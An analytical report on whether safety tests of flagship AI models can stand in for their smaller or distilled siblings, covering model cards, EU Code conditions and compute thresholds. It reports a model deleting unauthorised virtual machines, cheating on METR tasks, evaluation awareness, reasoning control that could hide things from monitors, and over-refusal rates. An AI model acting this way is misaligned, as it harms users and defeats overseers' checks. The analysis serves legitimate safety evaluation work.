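Similar conversations also tend to go the same way. If the 830 transcripts were ten versions each of 83 situations, and the model always did the same thing in all ten, the developer would really have 83 trials, and the upper limit would rise to 3.5%.

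Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for, because Haiku may have suspected a test in some conversations without mentioning it. Dropping the 9% of transcripts in which it showed signs of suspecting a test would leave about 755 and raise the limit only from 0.36% to 0.40%. If suspicion changed Haiku's behavior, a larger sample of the same scenarios would have the same error.

Anthropic's stated aim was only to catch "any large changes from prior models" that deserved a closer look. The audit suits that aim fairly well, because running similar scenarios on several models makes large differences between them easy to see, even if the scenarios are odd. It works less well when one model recognises tests more often than another, and Haiku recognised them more often than Opus 4.1.

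### What changed with Claude Haiku 5.5

Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 only some of its cybersecurity tests, and its policy at the time set no formal threshold in that area. A year later, it switched off Haiku 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards and tested how well the model could attack. According to Pogorelec, the model ran code of its choice in four of 410 attempts on known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On a set of multi-stage cyber challenges, Opus 5.5 completed 67.6%, Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, and a pre-release version of Haiku completed only 3.3%.

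These results matter for users as well as for safety. Haiku 5.5 has stricter cybersecurity safeguards than Haiku 4.5 but looser ones than Anthropic's other recent models, so it can help with a wider range of defensive work than Sonnet 5.5 can, though it still blocks penetration testing. If Anthropic had given Haiku 5.5 the same safeguards as its larger models, people doing harmless security work would have lost that help for little gain in safety.

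Anthropic also tested Haiku against prompt injection by attackers who adapt to the model's defences, and reported results with and without the extra detectors it can run alongside the model. Most of the other misuse and injection tests left out such production safeguards, so they measure Haiku's own resistance.

In biology and chemistry, the company relied more on comparison than it had a year earlier, using larger models' results to place Haiku 5.5 below the higher of the company's two thresholds.

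Even a model's own old scores can go out of date. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Haiku 4.5 wrongly refused 0.02% of harmless requests about sensitive topics. In the comparison published with Haiku 5.5, the rate was 3.05% for Haiku 4.5 and 0.82% for Haiku 5.5. The test or its set-up had evidently changed, so comparing the new model's 0.82% with the old 0.02% would wrongly suggest that these refusals had risen sharply when they had fallen.

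### Which GPT-5.6 models took which tests

OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 shows how a developer can divide the work within one release. All three models took a broad set of tests, but OpenAI reported many of the more demanding ones for Sol alone:

| Subject | Sol, Terra and Luna | Sol only |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Four tests for the High level | Three tests for the Critical level; SecureBio's assessment |
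| Cybersecurity | Hacking challenges and exploit benchmarks | Days-long search for flaws in real software; assessments by Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute |
| Content and health | Forbidden content in text and images; medical questions; simulated mental-health conversations | Forecast of content violations from past ChatGPT conversations |
| Conduct during tasks | Overwriting users' data; asking before risky actions | Forecasts of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's own coding work; outside tests for sabotage and scheming |
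| Ease of oversight | None | Whether a monitor can spot misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning; whether the model reasons about how it will be graded |
| Resistance to misuse | Refusals in biology and cybersecurity; prompt injection | None |

One more test, of whether a model can control its written reasoning when told to, covered Sol and Terra but not Luna.

The direct tests led OpenAI to give Terra and Luna its first High ratings for smaller members of a family. If OpenAI had assumed that small models would stay below High, as earlier ones had, it might have released Luna with too little protection.

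(The claim to be first needs a qualification. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, the company had already said it was treating that model as High in both areas, the first of its Instant models to get the rating. Instant was the quick model for everyday chats in ChatGPT. OpenAI presumably doesn't count it as a smaller member of the GPT-5.5 family.)

Leaving Terra and Luna out of the hardest capability tests is defensible, because if the flagship, Sol, falls short of the Critical threshold, weaker models in the family should too. That reasoning doesn't apply to the tests of conduct and oversight, most of which OpenAI ran only on Sol.

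In the card's introduction, OpenAI says that "GPT-5.6" has a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intend in coding tasks, although the coding simulation it describes used only Sol. In one incident inside the company, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those, possibly losing unsaved work. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning effort is partly responsible. Similar training may have given Terra and Luna the same habit, or a weaker or stronger one, and a forecast for Sol can't establish which.

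METR, which measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete on their own, also tested only Sol. It detected so much cheating by Sol that it did not consider its measurement of the model's abilities robust. People who use Luna as a cheap coding agent have a practical reason to know whether it cheats as often.

The test of control over written reasoning suggests that models in the same family can differ. OpenAI wants low scores because a model that can control its reasoning might be able to hide things from a monitor. When the reasoning ran to about 5,000 tokens, Sol followed instructions about it in 1.3% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Terra's score was close to those of earlier models. Relying on Sol's result would have made Terra look slightly harder to oversee than it was, which is harmless, but another such error might not be.

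### The August update and Grok 4 Fast

A month later OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT and tested both again, including on content, prompt injection, health and the biology tests for the High level. It ran the cybersecurity tests on near-final versions and said it had added no new training meant to improve cyber skills afterward. The update reports no outside assessments.

OpenAI did not repeat July's viral-shell prediction test, on which that month's Sol had come closest to a Critical-level biology threshold. It explained that a majority of the three tests determines the rating, and two had already come out below their thresholds, so the third could not change the result. That reasoning is sound for the rating, but skipping the test leaves no new information about where the margin was thinnest. OpenAI also skipped July's tests of AI self-improvement, saying the new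 Sol was about as capable as the old one. It gave no separate reason for skipping them on Luna.

Luna's profile was worth measuring because its new cyber results were mixed, which a single overall ranking of Luna and Sol would have hidden. OpenAI tested both models on simulated attacks against realistic networks. Luna succeeded in 8 of 13 scenarios, and Sol in 10 of the 12 for which it had a result. Luna also fell below the High threshold on a benchmark of attacks on web applications, but exceeded it on the harder hacking challenges. OpenAI kept the High designation.

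The gap between models in the same family can also change from one release to the next. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, Luna trailed Sol by 4.8 points in July and by 9.9 in August. OpenAI had changed both models in between. It also ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use the models that way, and those settings may explain much of the wider gap. Either way, a developer who estimated Luna's August score by subtracting July's gap from Sol's August score would have overestimated it.

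xAI tested the capabilities, tendencies and safeguards of Grok 4 Fast directly. The model's honesty scores depended heavily on whether it reasoned before answering, so a developer who tests every model but only in one mode can still miss a large difference in behaviour.

### Variants stronger than the tested model

Developers sometimes sell a version that is more powerful than the one they tested most. Critics objected that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro without separate evaluations. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's approach to the next Pro version, which runs the same model as GPT-5.5 with extra computing power working in parallel on each answer. OpenAI generally accepts the base model's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, but tests Pro separately where it judges that this setting "could materially impact the relevant risks".

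Test results from one setting of a model are a more reasonable proxy for another setting than for a separately trained sibling, because both settings use the same weights. This applies at least to tendencies and trained refusals. But testing a weaker setting can't rule out dangerous capabilities in a stronger one, which may cross a threshold that the weaker one stays below.

The extra computing made little difference on two of the Critical-level biology tests for which OpenAI later published Pro scores. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 16.5% on DNA design, where GPT-5.5 scored 13.8%, and 0.0% on finding the protein that binds, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. All of these scores are so far below the thresholds that GPT-5.5 was an adequate proxy for Pro. The margin is much thinner on the viral-shell test, for which the same card includes no Pro score. Extra computing could plausibly help there, because a model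 can try several statistical approaches and keep the best, so a separate test of Pro would be worthwhile.

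## Rules that allow one model's results to stand for another's

A developer may reuse the flagship's results for a sibling if it meets written conditions, a middle course between always relying on the flagship and testing every sibling. The fullest set of conditions comes from the European Union. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, called models with "systemic risk", and a voluntary code from July 2025, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describes one way to fulfil them. The code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, explains when a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it already has.

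The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a small model can qualify for one risk but not for another. Every company that signs the Code must consider at least four risks: loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### What the EU test requires

The comparison starts from a "safe reference model". This is normally a model that has been through the Code's full assessment, in which the developer works out how the model could cause serious harm, evaluates it, estimates the risk and concludes that the risk is acceptable with a safety margin. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules, must have received the developer's report on the model.

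The developer also needs to know the reference model well. Under the Code, a developer that built the model itself is presumed to. A company that distilled a rival's model through its public interface would struggle to use that model as a reference, because it would lack the weights and most of the details. Finally, there must be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

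The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. After looking for ways the model could cause the harm, the developer does not foresee any that differ materially from those for the reference model.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
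3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that it could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk. Relevant differences include architecture, capabilities, propensities, access to tools, and safety mitigations. It must also have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased.

The Code requires developers to leave a safety margin wide enough to account for measurement error and missing information. This requirement resembles the margin argument for capabilities, but it also covers tendencies and safeguards.

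The benchmark condition works best for tests of dangerous skills, where a lower score means a safer model. On OpenAI's test of destructive actions, a higher score is better, so Luna, which scored below Sol, would satisfy the condition if a developer read it literally. Reversing the comparison for such tests would be sensible and would fit the Code's instruction that signatories interpret it in light of its purpose. The known-differences condition should also prevent this mistake once the developer has seen the scores.

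Each comparison covers a single version of a model. If July's Luna had qualified, August's would still have needed a comparison of its own.

### A distilled sibling with different safety training

Suppose a developer has fully assessed its flagship and trained a smaller model on the flagship's outputs. The smaller model scores two or three points lower on general benchmarks. The developer also gave it different safety training, with fewer examples of refusals, because users had complained that the flagship refused harmless requests.

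The flagship qualifies as the reference model. The developer then has to consider whether the student creates any new way to cause harm. The student's lower price might matter, since it could make an attack that needs thousands of model runs affordable, and the Code lists scalability and the number of users among the sources of systemic risk. Suppose the developer finds nothing materially new.

The general benchmarks don't settle the next condition, because the tests have to be relevant to the risk. For biology, that could mean questions about laboratory troubleshooting. For cybersecurity, it could mean hacking challenges. Suppose the student scores below the flagship on all of them. (A higher score on even one would need an explanation, as Haiku 4.5's unexpectedly good result on a virology task would have done.)

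That leaves the known differences, and this condition decides the case. Different safety training doesn't defeat the claim by itself. The developer has to judge whether it could foreseeably make the student materially riskier, and the answer depends on what it has measured:

- If the student gives in to jailbreaks much more often than the flagship, the claim fails for biological weapons, unless external filters make up the difference.
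- If the student resists them about as well, the claim can succeed.
- If the developer never ran the comparison, it knows that the training changed but not what the change did.

In the untested case, the developer could argue only weakly that it knows of no difference that would increase the risk, because anyone who removes refusal examples can foresee weaker refusals. The argument would be much stronger if the developer had changed only the training that sets the student's tone and this happened to weaken its refusals just as much, even though the student would be equally dangerous.

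The word "known" therefore matters, because it seems to give developers a reason not to look. The Code limits this by requiring signatories to evaluate the student themselves with state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and to send the AI Office a written justification that addresses the conditions. A developer that did both properly would probably discover the weaker refusals. One that tested only for dangerous skills might miss them, and its justification could still look complete to a regulator with no other information about the student.

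Whether the teacher's results can stand for the student's may also differ by risk. If the developer puts the same well-tested biology filter around both models, the teacher's results on biological weapons may stand for the student's, even though the student's refusals are weaker. The filter doesn't address a tendency to deceive or to resist correction, so the developer would need separate evidence for loss of control.

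### What the developer can skip

A developer whose model qualifies for a particular risk doesn't need independent outside experts to evaluate it for that risk before release. After release, the developer also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning, or the version with the fewest safeguards.

If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can skip the report update it would otherwise have to send the AI Office every six months for its most capable models. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of the model's safety report. It must still run its own evaluations, maintain its safeguards and report serious incidents.

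The Code therefore relaxes outside scrutiny much more than internal testing. Anthropic did something similar with Haiku 4.5, running its own behavioural audit but skipping testing by government partners.

The exemption can also lapse. If the flagship stops qualifying as a safe reference model, perhaps because of a newly discovered problem, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it skipped.

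### Whether the law covers the small model at all

These conditions matter only if the distilled model counts as a model with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model does if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A flagship can be far above that threshold while its distilled model is below it, so the distilled model's status can depend on which operations the developer has to count.

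The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) don't count the computing used to train a distilled model's teacher toward the distilled model's own total. But if the teacher generates training data that the developer keeps private, the developer must count the computing used to generate it, including any text later discarded. If the distilled model starts from the flagship's weights, the computing used to train the flagship also counts.

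These rules can put very similar students on different sides of the line. The guidelines estimate training compute as

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A student with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about $1.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters wrote one trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes roughly a third of the computing per token that training does, so this adds about $10^{24}$ operations. The total is $2.8 \times 10^{24}$, well below the threshold.

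Now suppose the teacher wrote ten trillion tokens and the developer kept only the best tenth. The student is the same size and trains on the same amount of text, but its total training compute is now about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which is above the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. If the developer made the synthetic data public, it wouldn't need to count the compute used to generate that data.

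Lawyers have disagreed with this reading. The Technology's Legal Edge article *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) tells companies to include the original model's compute when they assess a distilled model. This contradicts the guidelines, which list the training of parent models used in distillation among the exclusions.

It is harder to decide whether the student is a separate model. The Commission acknowledges that distillation makes this unclear, and it treats everything a developer does after a large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under that approach, a compressed copy of the flagship probably falls under the same duties as the flagship, while a student with its own large pre-training run is probably a new model. The European Commission's consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the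 Commission guidelines* (2025), proposed a more precise test. A developer's modification of its own model would have created a distinct model, with its own risk assessment, if it significantly changed the systemic risk. The draft presumed such a change whenever the modification used more than about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The final guidelines dropped that test and kept a one-third rule only for companies that modify someone else's model.

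According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to theirs. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for guidelines on the same subject, so the guidelines may have changed, but it doesn't discuss distillation.

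California and New York set a higher threshold. Both now define a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act explicitly covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model or its outputs if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that removed this provision. The first version would have covered a distilled model that cost $6 million to distil, but the amended one covers it only if the model itself passes $10^{26}$ operations.

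| Law | Threshold in operations | Treatment of a distilled model | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | $10^{25}$ | Counts private synthetic data but excludes the teacher's training | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | No separate rule | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $10^{26}$ | No separate rule since the amendment | In force from 1 January 2027 |

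Both states require a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies one. This requirement doesn't apply to a student model below the threshold, no matter how closely it matches its teacher.

### What triggers a new assessment inside companies

Companies set their own rules for when a model needs a new assessment, based mostly on capability. In its 2026 model cards, Google looks for meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance over the reference model. The rules don't exempt a model for being small or require an extra test because it was distilled.

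OpenAI mentioned distillation in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its High and Critical levels. The policy covered every frontier model that OpenAI planned to release, as well as distilled models and incremental updates that showed unexpectedly significant gains in capability. Distillation alone therefore did not trigger an assessment. OpenAI went further with GPT-5.6 by running the tests for the High level on Terra and Luna as well as Sol.

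When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, its Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. A model met that description if it represented a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) on tests in risky areas, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Anthropic has since changed its thresholds, and it tested Haiku 5.5 for unintended behaviour even though larger Claude models were more capable.

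The hypothetical student's slightly lower scores and weaker refusals would probably not have triggered a new capability assessment under any of these rules. The EU test covers safety training directly, so it is the better rule for this case. Companies can add it to their own policies, and a template safety framework from METR (2025) includes a section on similarly safe or safer models.

### Objections to the rules

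One weakness of the EU test is that it removes outside checks where the developer's own judgement matters most. A developer has an interest in finding that its cheaper model qualifies, and if the model does qualify, the public may never see the comparison. The main counterargument is that the AI Office still receives the full justification. Outside evaluators are also scarce, and the Commission accepts in its guidelines that their field is still developing. Sending them to the flagship first makes sense for dangerous skills but less so for tendencies, and publishing a short table comparing the two models' behaviour would take the developer little work.

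The exception for older models is another weakness, because a model that was on the EU market before the Code's publication can serve as a reference without having had the full assessment. This matters less each year, since a new model qualifies only if it scores no higher than the old one on the relevant benchmarks. The exception could still help a developer of very small models.

The six-month grace period also looks generous. If a developer discovers that its flagship deceives people in some situations, a student trained on that flagship's outputs could stay on sale for months before anyone completes the skipped tests. The developer's other duties still apply during that time, so if it finds the student's own risk unacceptable, it must act without waiting for the six months to end.

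The Code may do more than a developer's informal practice to prevent chains of comparison, in which each model is judged safe by comparison with the one before it. A reference model released since the Code's publication must have completed the full assessment, and a model that qualified as similarly safe has skipped parts of it. This seems to mean that such a model can't serve as the reference for the next one, which would keep small capability gains from building up unnoticed over several releases.

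Compute thresholds can miss a student model that used little compute to learn dangerous skills from a strong teacher, and they can also cover models far behind the frontier. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter worried about the second problem. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they wrote that they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, while estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass $10^{25}$ operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and explore criteria based on capability.

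One argument for using compute as the threshold is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and can designate strong models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. But that power only helps with distilled models if the Commission finds out how capable they are, and a developer below the threshold doesn't have to send it a safety report. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that the Commission planned to review the threshold this year but had given work on the systemic-risk criteria a lower priority.

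## Whether the smaller model is weaker in every dangerous skill

A flagship's safety results can apply to a smaller sibling only if the sibling is no better at the dangerous skill being tested. Developers have published enough scores to check this condition, which mostly holds for models released together but often fails when the smaller model is newer than the flagship.

### Sol, Terra and Luna

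OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family is good evidence for the claim. Sol, Terra and Luna finished in that order on OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model attacks a deliberately vulnerable program or system to retrieve a hidden string.

The biology results are less uniform. Sol beat its siblings on three of OpenAI's four tests for the High level. For one of the three, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out lab procedures they had used, made up mistakes in carrying them out, and described how each experiment failed. Sol correctly diagnosed 48.0% of the 156 problems, above the indicative threshold of 36.4%.

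Terra scored 84.1% on the fourth test, the highest of the three and above the expert baseline of 80%. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that lab workers rarely write down.

This is weak evidence that Terra knows more than Sol. On 60 questions, a score of 84.1% has a standard error of about 4.7 points. OpenAI also counted every refusal as a correct answer, so a model could raise its score by refusing more often. Even Terra scored below the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI suspects that the test is now too easy to separate strong models and that the difference is noise.

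### Gemini 3.5 Flash and its reference model

Google DeepMind relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results when it released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. In the model card for that release, 3.5 Flash beats 3.1 Pro on 10 of the 13 rows where both have scores. The table shows eight of those rows, along with the scores of the earlier Gemini 3 Flash.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 3 Flash | 3.5 Flash | 3.1 Pro |
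|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-bench 2.1 | Coding in a terminal | 58.0% | 76.2% | 70.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 49.6% | 55.1% | 54.2% |
| MCP Atlas | Multi-step work with outside tools | 62.0% | 83.6% | 78.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer | 65.1% | 78.4% | 76.2% |
| Finance Agent v2 | Financial analysis | 42.6% | 57.9% | 43.0% |
| MRCR v2, 128k tokens | Finding details in long texts | 67.2% | 77.3% | 84.9% |
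| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions | 33.7% | 40.2% | 44.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 33.6% | 72.1% | 77.1% |

3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro belong to different generations, and Google does not say that Flash was distilled from Pro, so the table can't show the effects of distillation. It does show how quickly a small model can overtake an older flagship. Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, beats 3.1 Pro on only one of the 13 rows, while 3.5 Flash, released five months later, beats 3.1 Pro on ten.

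Some of these leads are small enough to disappear when someone runs the test again. In May, Google reported scores on Terminal-bench 2.1 of 70.3% for 3.1 Pro and 76.2% for 3.5 Flash. In July, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.6 Flash listed 3.1 Pro at 73.8% and 3.5 Flash still at 76.2%, which reduced 3.5 Flash's lead from 5.9 points to 2.4.

Flash is mostly ahead of Pro on coding, tool use and office work, while Pro is ahead on academic questions and puzzles. If dangerous skills follow the same pattern, Pro's results are a safer substitute for testing Flash in biology, which relies heavily on expert knowledge, than in hacking, which relies heavily on coding and tool use. That would support Google's decision to run extra cybersecurity tests on 3.5 Flash.

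By July, 3.6 Flash was ahead of 3.1 Pro on all ten rows of Google's table where both had scores, though Google had dropped Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2 from the table. One of the largest gaps was on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, where Flash scored 63.9% and Pro 42.6%. Google's framework tracks a closely related danger, that a model could speed up or automate AI research. But Google found no material increase over Pro in any of the framework's domains.

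That conclusion was probably right. A month later Google DeepMind tested 3.7 Flash directly and found that it could complete individual coding tasks but needed human help to combine them into a whole research project. The newer model stayed below the alert threshold for AI research, so 3.6 Flash was very likely below it too. But a 21-point gap on a related benchmark was a good reason to test 3.6 Flash directly in July.

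### Training for one kind of work

A sibling can also outperform a stronger model at a particular job because its developer trained it for that job. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes results from a "cyber range" of 15 simulated network attacks. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, passed 12 scenarios, while the newer, general-purpose GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 11.

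The older GPT-5.2-Codex passed only eight, but one of them was an attack using a leaked login token, which both of the stronger models failed in every trial. Luck could explain this, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 trials. OpenAI also doesn't describe the Codex models as smaller, so this isn't a comparison between a flagship and its smaller versions. But the result does show that a lower total score doesn't guarantee a lower score on every task.

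Google has specialised a small model much more deliberately. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) describes a version of 3.5 Flash that Google fine-tuned to find, confirm and patch software flaws. Google ran several models the same number of times on Chrome's V8 engine. The specialised model found 55 distinct flaws, the ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Ten of the 55 were flaws that neither of the other two models found.

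(The comparison with Claude is limited. Google ran it, and Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's newest model. In a related test on Chrome's code, Google left out newer competing models because their safeguards made them refuse the work.)

Google's security team also used the specialised model on the company's own systems. It found serious flaws in public interfaces and in a sensitive internal service within two hours. It then wrote an attack that worked every time and got past two standard memory protections. Google plans to offer the model only to governments and trusted partners. Google's finding that ordinary 3.5 Flash is below the critical level can't cover a version trained to be better at the skill being assessed.

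### Whether general benchmarks predict dangerous skills

A developer that hasn't tested a smaller model for dangerous skills might estimate them from its general benchmark scores. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for this. It compared many language models and found that a single general capability score accounted for most of the variation in their benchmark results. Models with higher general scores also tended to do better on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

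But a strong correlation across many models can be much weaker among close relatives. A collection that runs from tiny models to flagships contains huge differences in general ability, and those differences produce much of the correlation. In a family whose members have similar general scores, other influences on dangerous skills account for more of the variation. If the relationship is otherwise the same in both groups, the correlation in the narrower group is

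$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2k^2}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation across all models, and $k$ is the spread of general scores in the narrower group divided by their spread across all models. If $r$ is 0.9 and the narrower group has a quarter of the spread, $r'$ is about 0.46. A general benchmark that predicts virology skill very well across all models would then be a poor predictor of which of two sibling models is better at it.

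In Google's July table of six models from four companies, the ranking depends heavily on the benchmark. The rankings on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-bench have a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order on both, but the correlation between SWE-Bench Pro and MLE-Bench is only 0.26. xAI's Grok 4.5 came first on SWE-Bench Pro and fifth on MLE-Bench. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but in this table a model's coding score on SWE-Bench Pro was a poor guide to its skill in machine-learning research, as measured by MLE-Bench.

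GPT-5.4 mini, a small model that OpenAI released in March 2026, shows the same problem within a family. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* gives it 54.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, against 57.7% for GPT-5.4. Mini did worse than GPT-5.4 on all 16 benchmarks in the announcement, which supports the idea that smaller siblings are weaker. But the gap varied enormously. It was 15 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and on a test of finding details in very long texts, mini scored 33.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 79.3%. (OpenAI also quotes a customer who got the opposite result, with mini completing more of the customer's own tasks than GPT-5.4.)

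On hacking tests the gap was small. OpenAI gives these scores in an appendix to the GPT-5.4 card:

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 88.23% | 81.32% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | 86.27% | 83.33% |

SWE-Bench Pro would have predicted these gaps fairly well, while Terminal-Bench and the long-text test would have made mini look much weaker at hacking than it was. Nobody could have known which benchmark to trust without running the hacking tests.

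OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the two scores correspond to 88 and 85 successes in 102 attempts. Despite the similar scores, OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 as High in cybersecurity and judged mini to be below High. It's hard to see why from what OpenAI published. GPT-5.4 met the threshold on each of three tests, so OpenAI couldn't rule out the High level. Mini presumably missed at least one of those thresholds, but OpenAI doesn't say which, and the appendix has no result for mini on the third test, the cyber range.

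Mini even outscored GPT-5.4, 7.5% to 4.16%, on one test of AI research skill, which asks models to diagnose problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The test has only 20 problems, so the difference is less than one problem. OpenAI placed both models below High in AI self-improvement.

### Many cheap attempts

Most comparisons give each model the same number of attempts, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed budget. *GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano* (Willison, 2026) lists GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Mini costs $0.75 and $4.50, which is 30% as much in each case.

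Suppose an attack that uses 10 dollars' worth of tokens on the flagship costs 3 dollars on the small model. (This assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, though a weaker model may need more.) The flagship succeeds in 20% of attempts and the small model in 10%. With a budget of 30 dollars, an attacker can try three times with the flagship or ten times with the small model. If attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, the chances of at least one success are

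$$1 - (1 - 0.20)^3 \approx 0.49 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - (1 - 0.10)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

The weaker model gives the attacker the better chance. On the same budget, it would match the flagship with a success rate of only about 6.5% per attempt.

The result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose the small model's 10% success rate is an average of 20% against half of all targets and 0% against the rest. More attempts can make up for chance failures against the first half, but they don't help against the second. The model's chance of at least one success in ten attempts against a random target is then half of $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 0.45. That is slightly worse than the flagship's chance, if the flagship's attempts are still independent.

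Cheap attempts also help only if the attacker can easily tell which one worked. This is often easy in hacking, where a working attack produces an obvious result. In biology, testing a suggested procedure may take weeks in a lab, and each failure uses up materials. Defenders may also notice repeated attempts, which is partly why OpenAI counts consistency among the skills needed for serious cyberattacks.

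Google already runs a cheap model repeatedly for defence. CodeMender, its software-repair agent, can call 3.5 Flash Cyber up to five times before producing one report. According to Popa and Flynn, the repeated calls made it competitive with much larger models on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws. The model's specialised training also contributed. For the comparison, Google used the scores that other developers reported for their own models.

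A developer could account for this by comparing models at equal cost as well as with equal attempts. OpenAI's capture-the-flag score for GPT-5.4 counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. An attacker could buy 40 attempts from mini for the price of those 12. Mini's score after 40 attempts would have been a useful addition to the 81.32% that OpenAI reported.

### Ability that a test does not bring out

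A test score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, so comparing two models' scores can mislead. If the tests bring out most of what the flagship can do but less of what the smaller model can do, the smaller model will look weaker than it is.

Refusals can make a larger model score below a smaller one. On an earlier version of the practical-knowledge test that Terra later led, OpenAI reported 71.67% for GPT-5.4 mini and 65.00% for GPT-5.4, which had refused or only partly answered many questions. When OpenAI counted such responses as correct, GPT-5.4 rose to 83.8% and mini to 77.77%. Neither set of scores is exact, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. Testing versions of both models without refusal training would give a cleaner comparison. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, tested such a version of Sol, and either that version or the ordinary Sol set new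 records on several expert-level biology tests.

The same problem affected OpenAI's decision to rate mini below High in biology. OpenAI compared mini with GPT-5, an older flagship, and found mini weaker on three of four tests. When it counted mini's refusals as correct answers, mini was stronger on three of the four. OpenAI described this adjustment as very conservative and concluded that the two models were closely comparable.

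OpenAI then relied on a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with GPT-5 added partway through, and the other had only the internet. On the main measure, 5.2% of the AI group completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. OpenAI took this as compelling evidence that GPT-5 had not reached High and concluded that mini hadn't either.

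A laboratory trial is better evidence than a multiple-choice test, but this one was inconclusive. The pooled estimate was that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with no help or with more than doubling a novice's chances. The result also applies to mini only if mini is no more useful in a lab than GPT-5, which the benchmarks did not establish.

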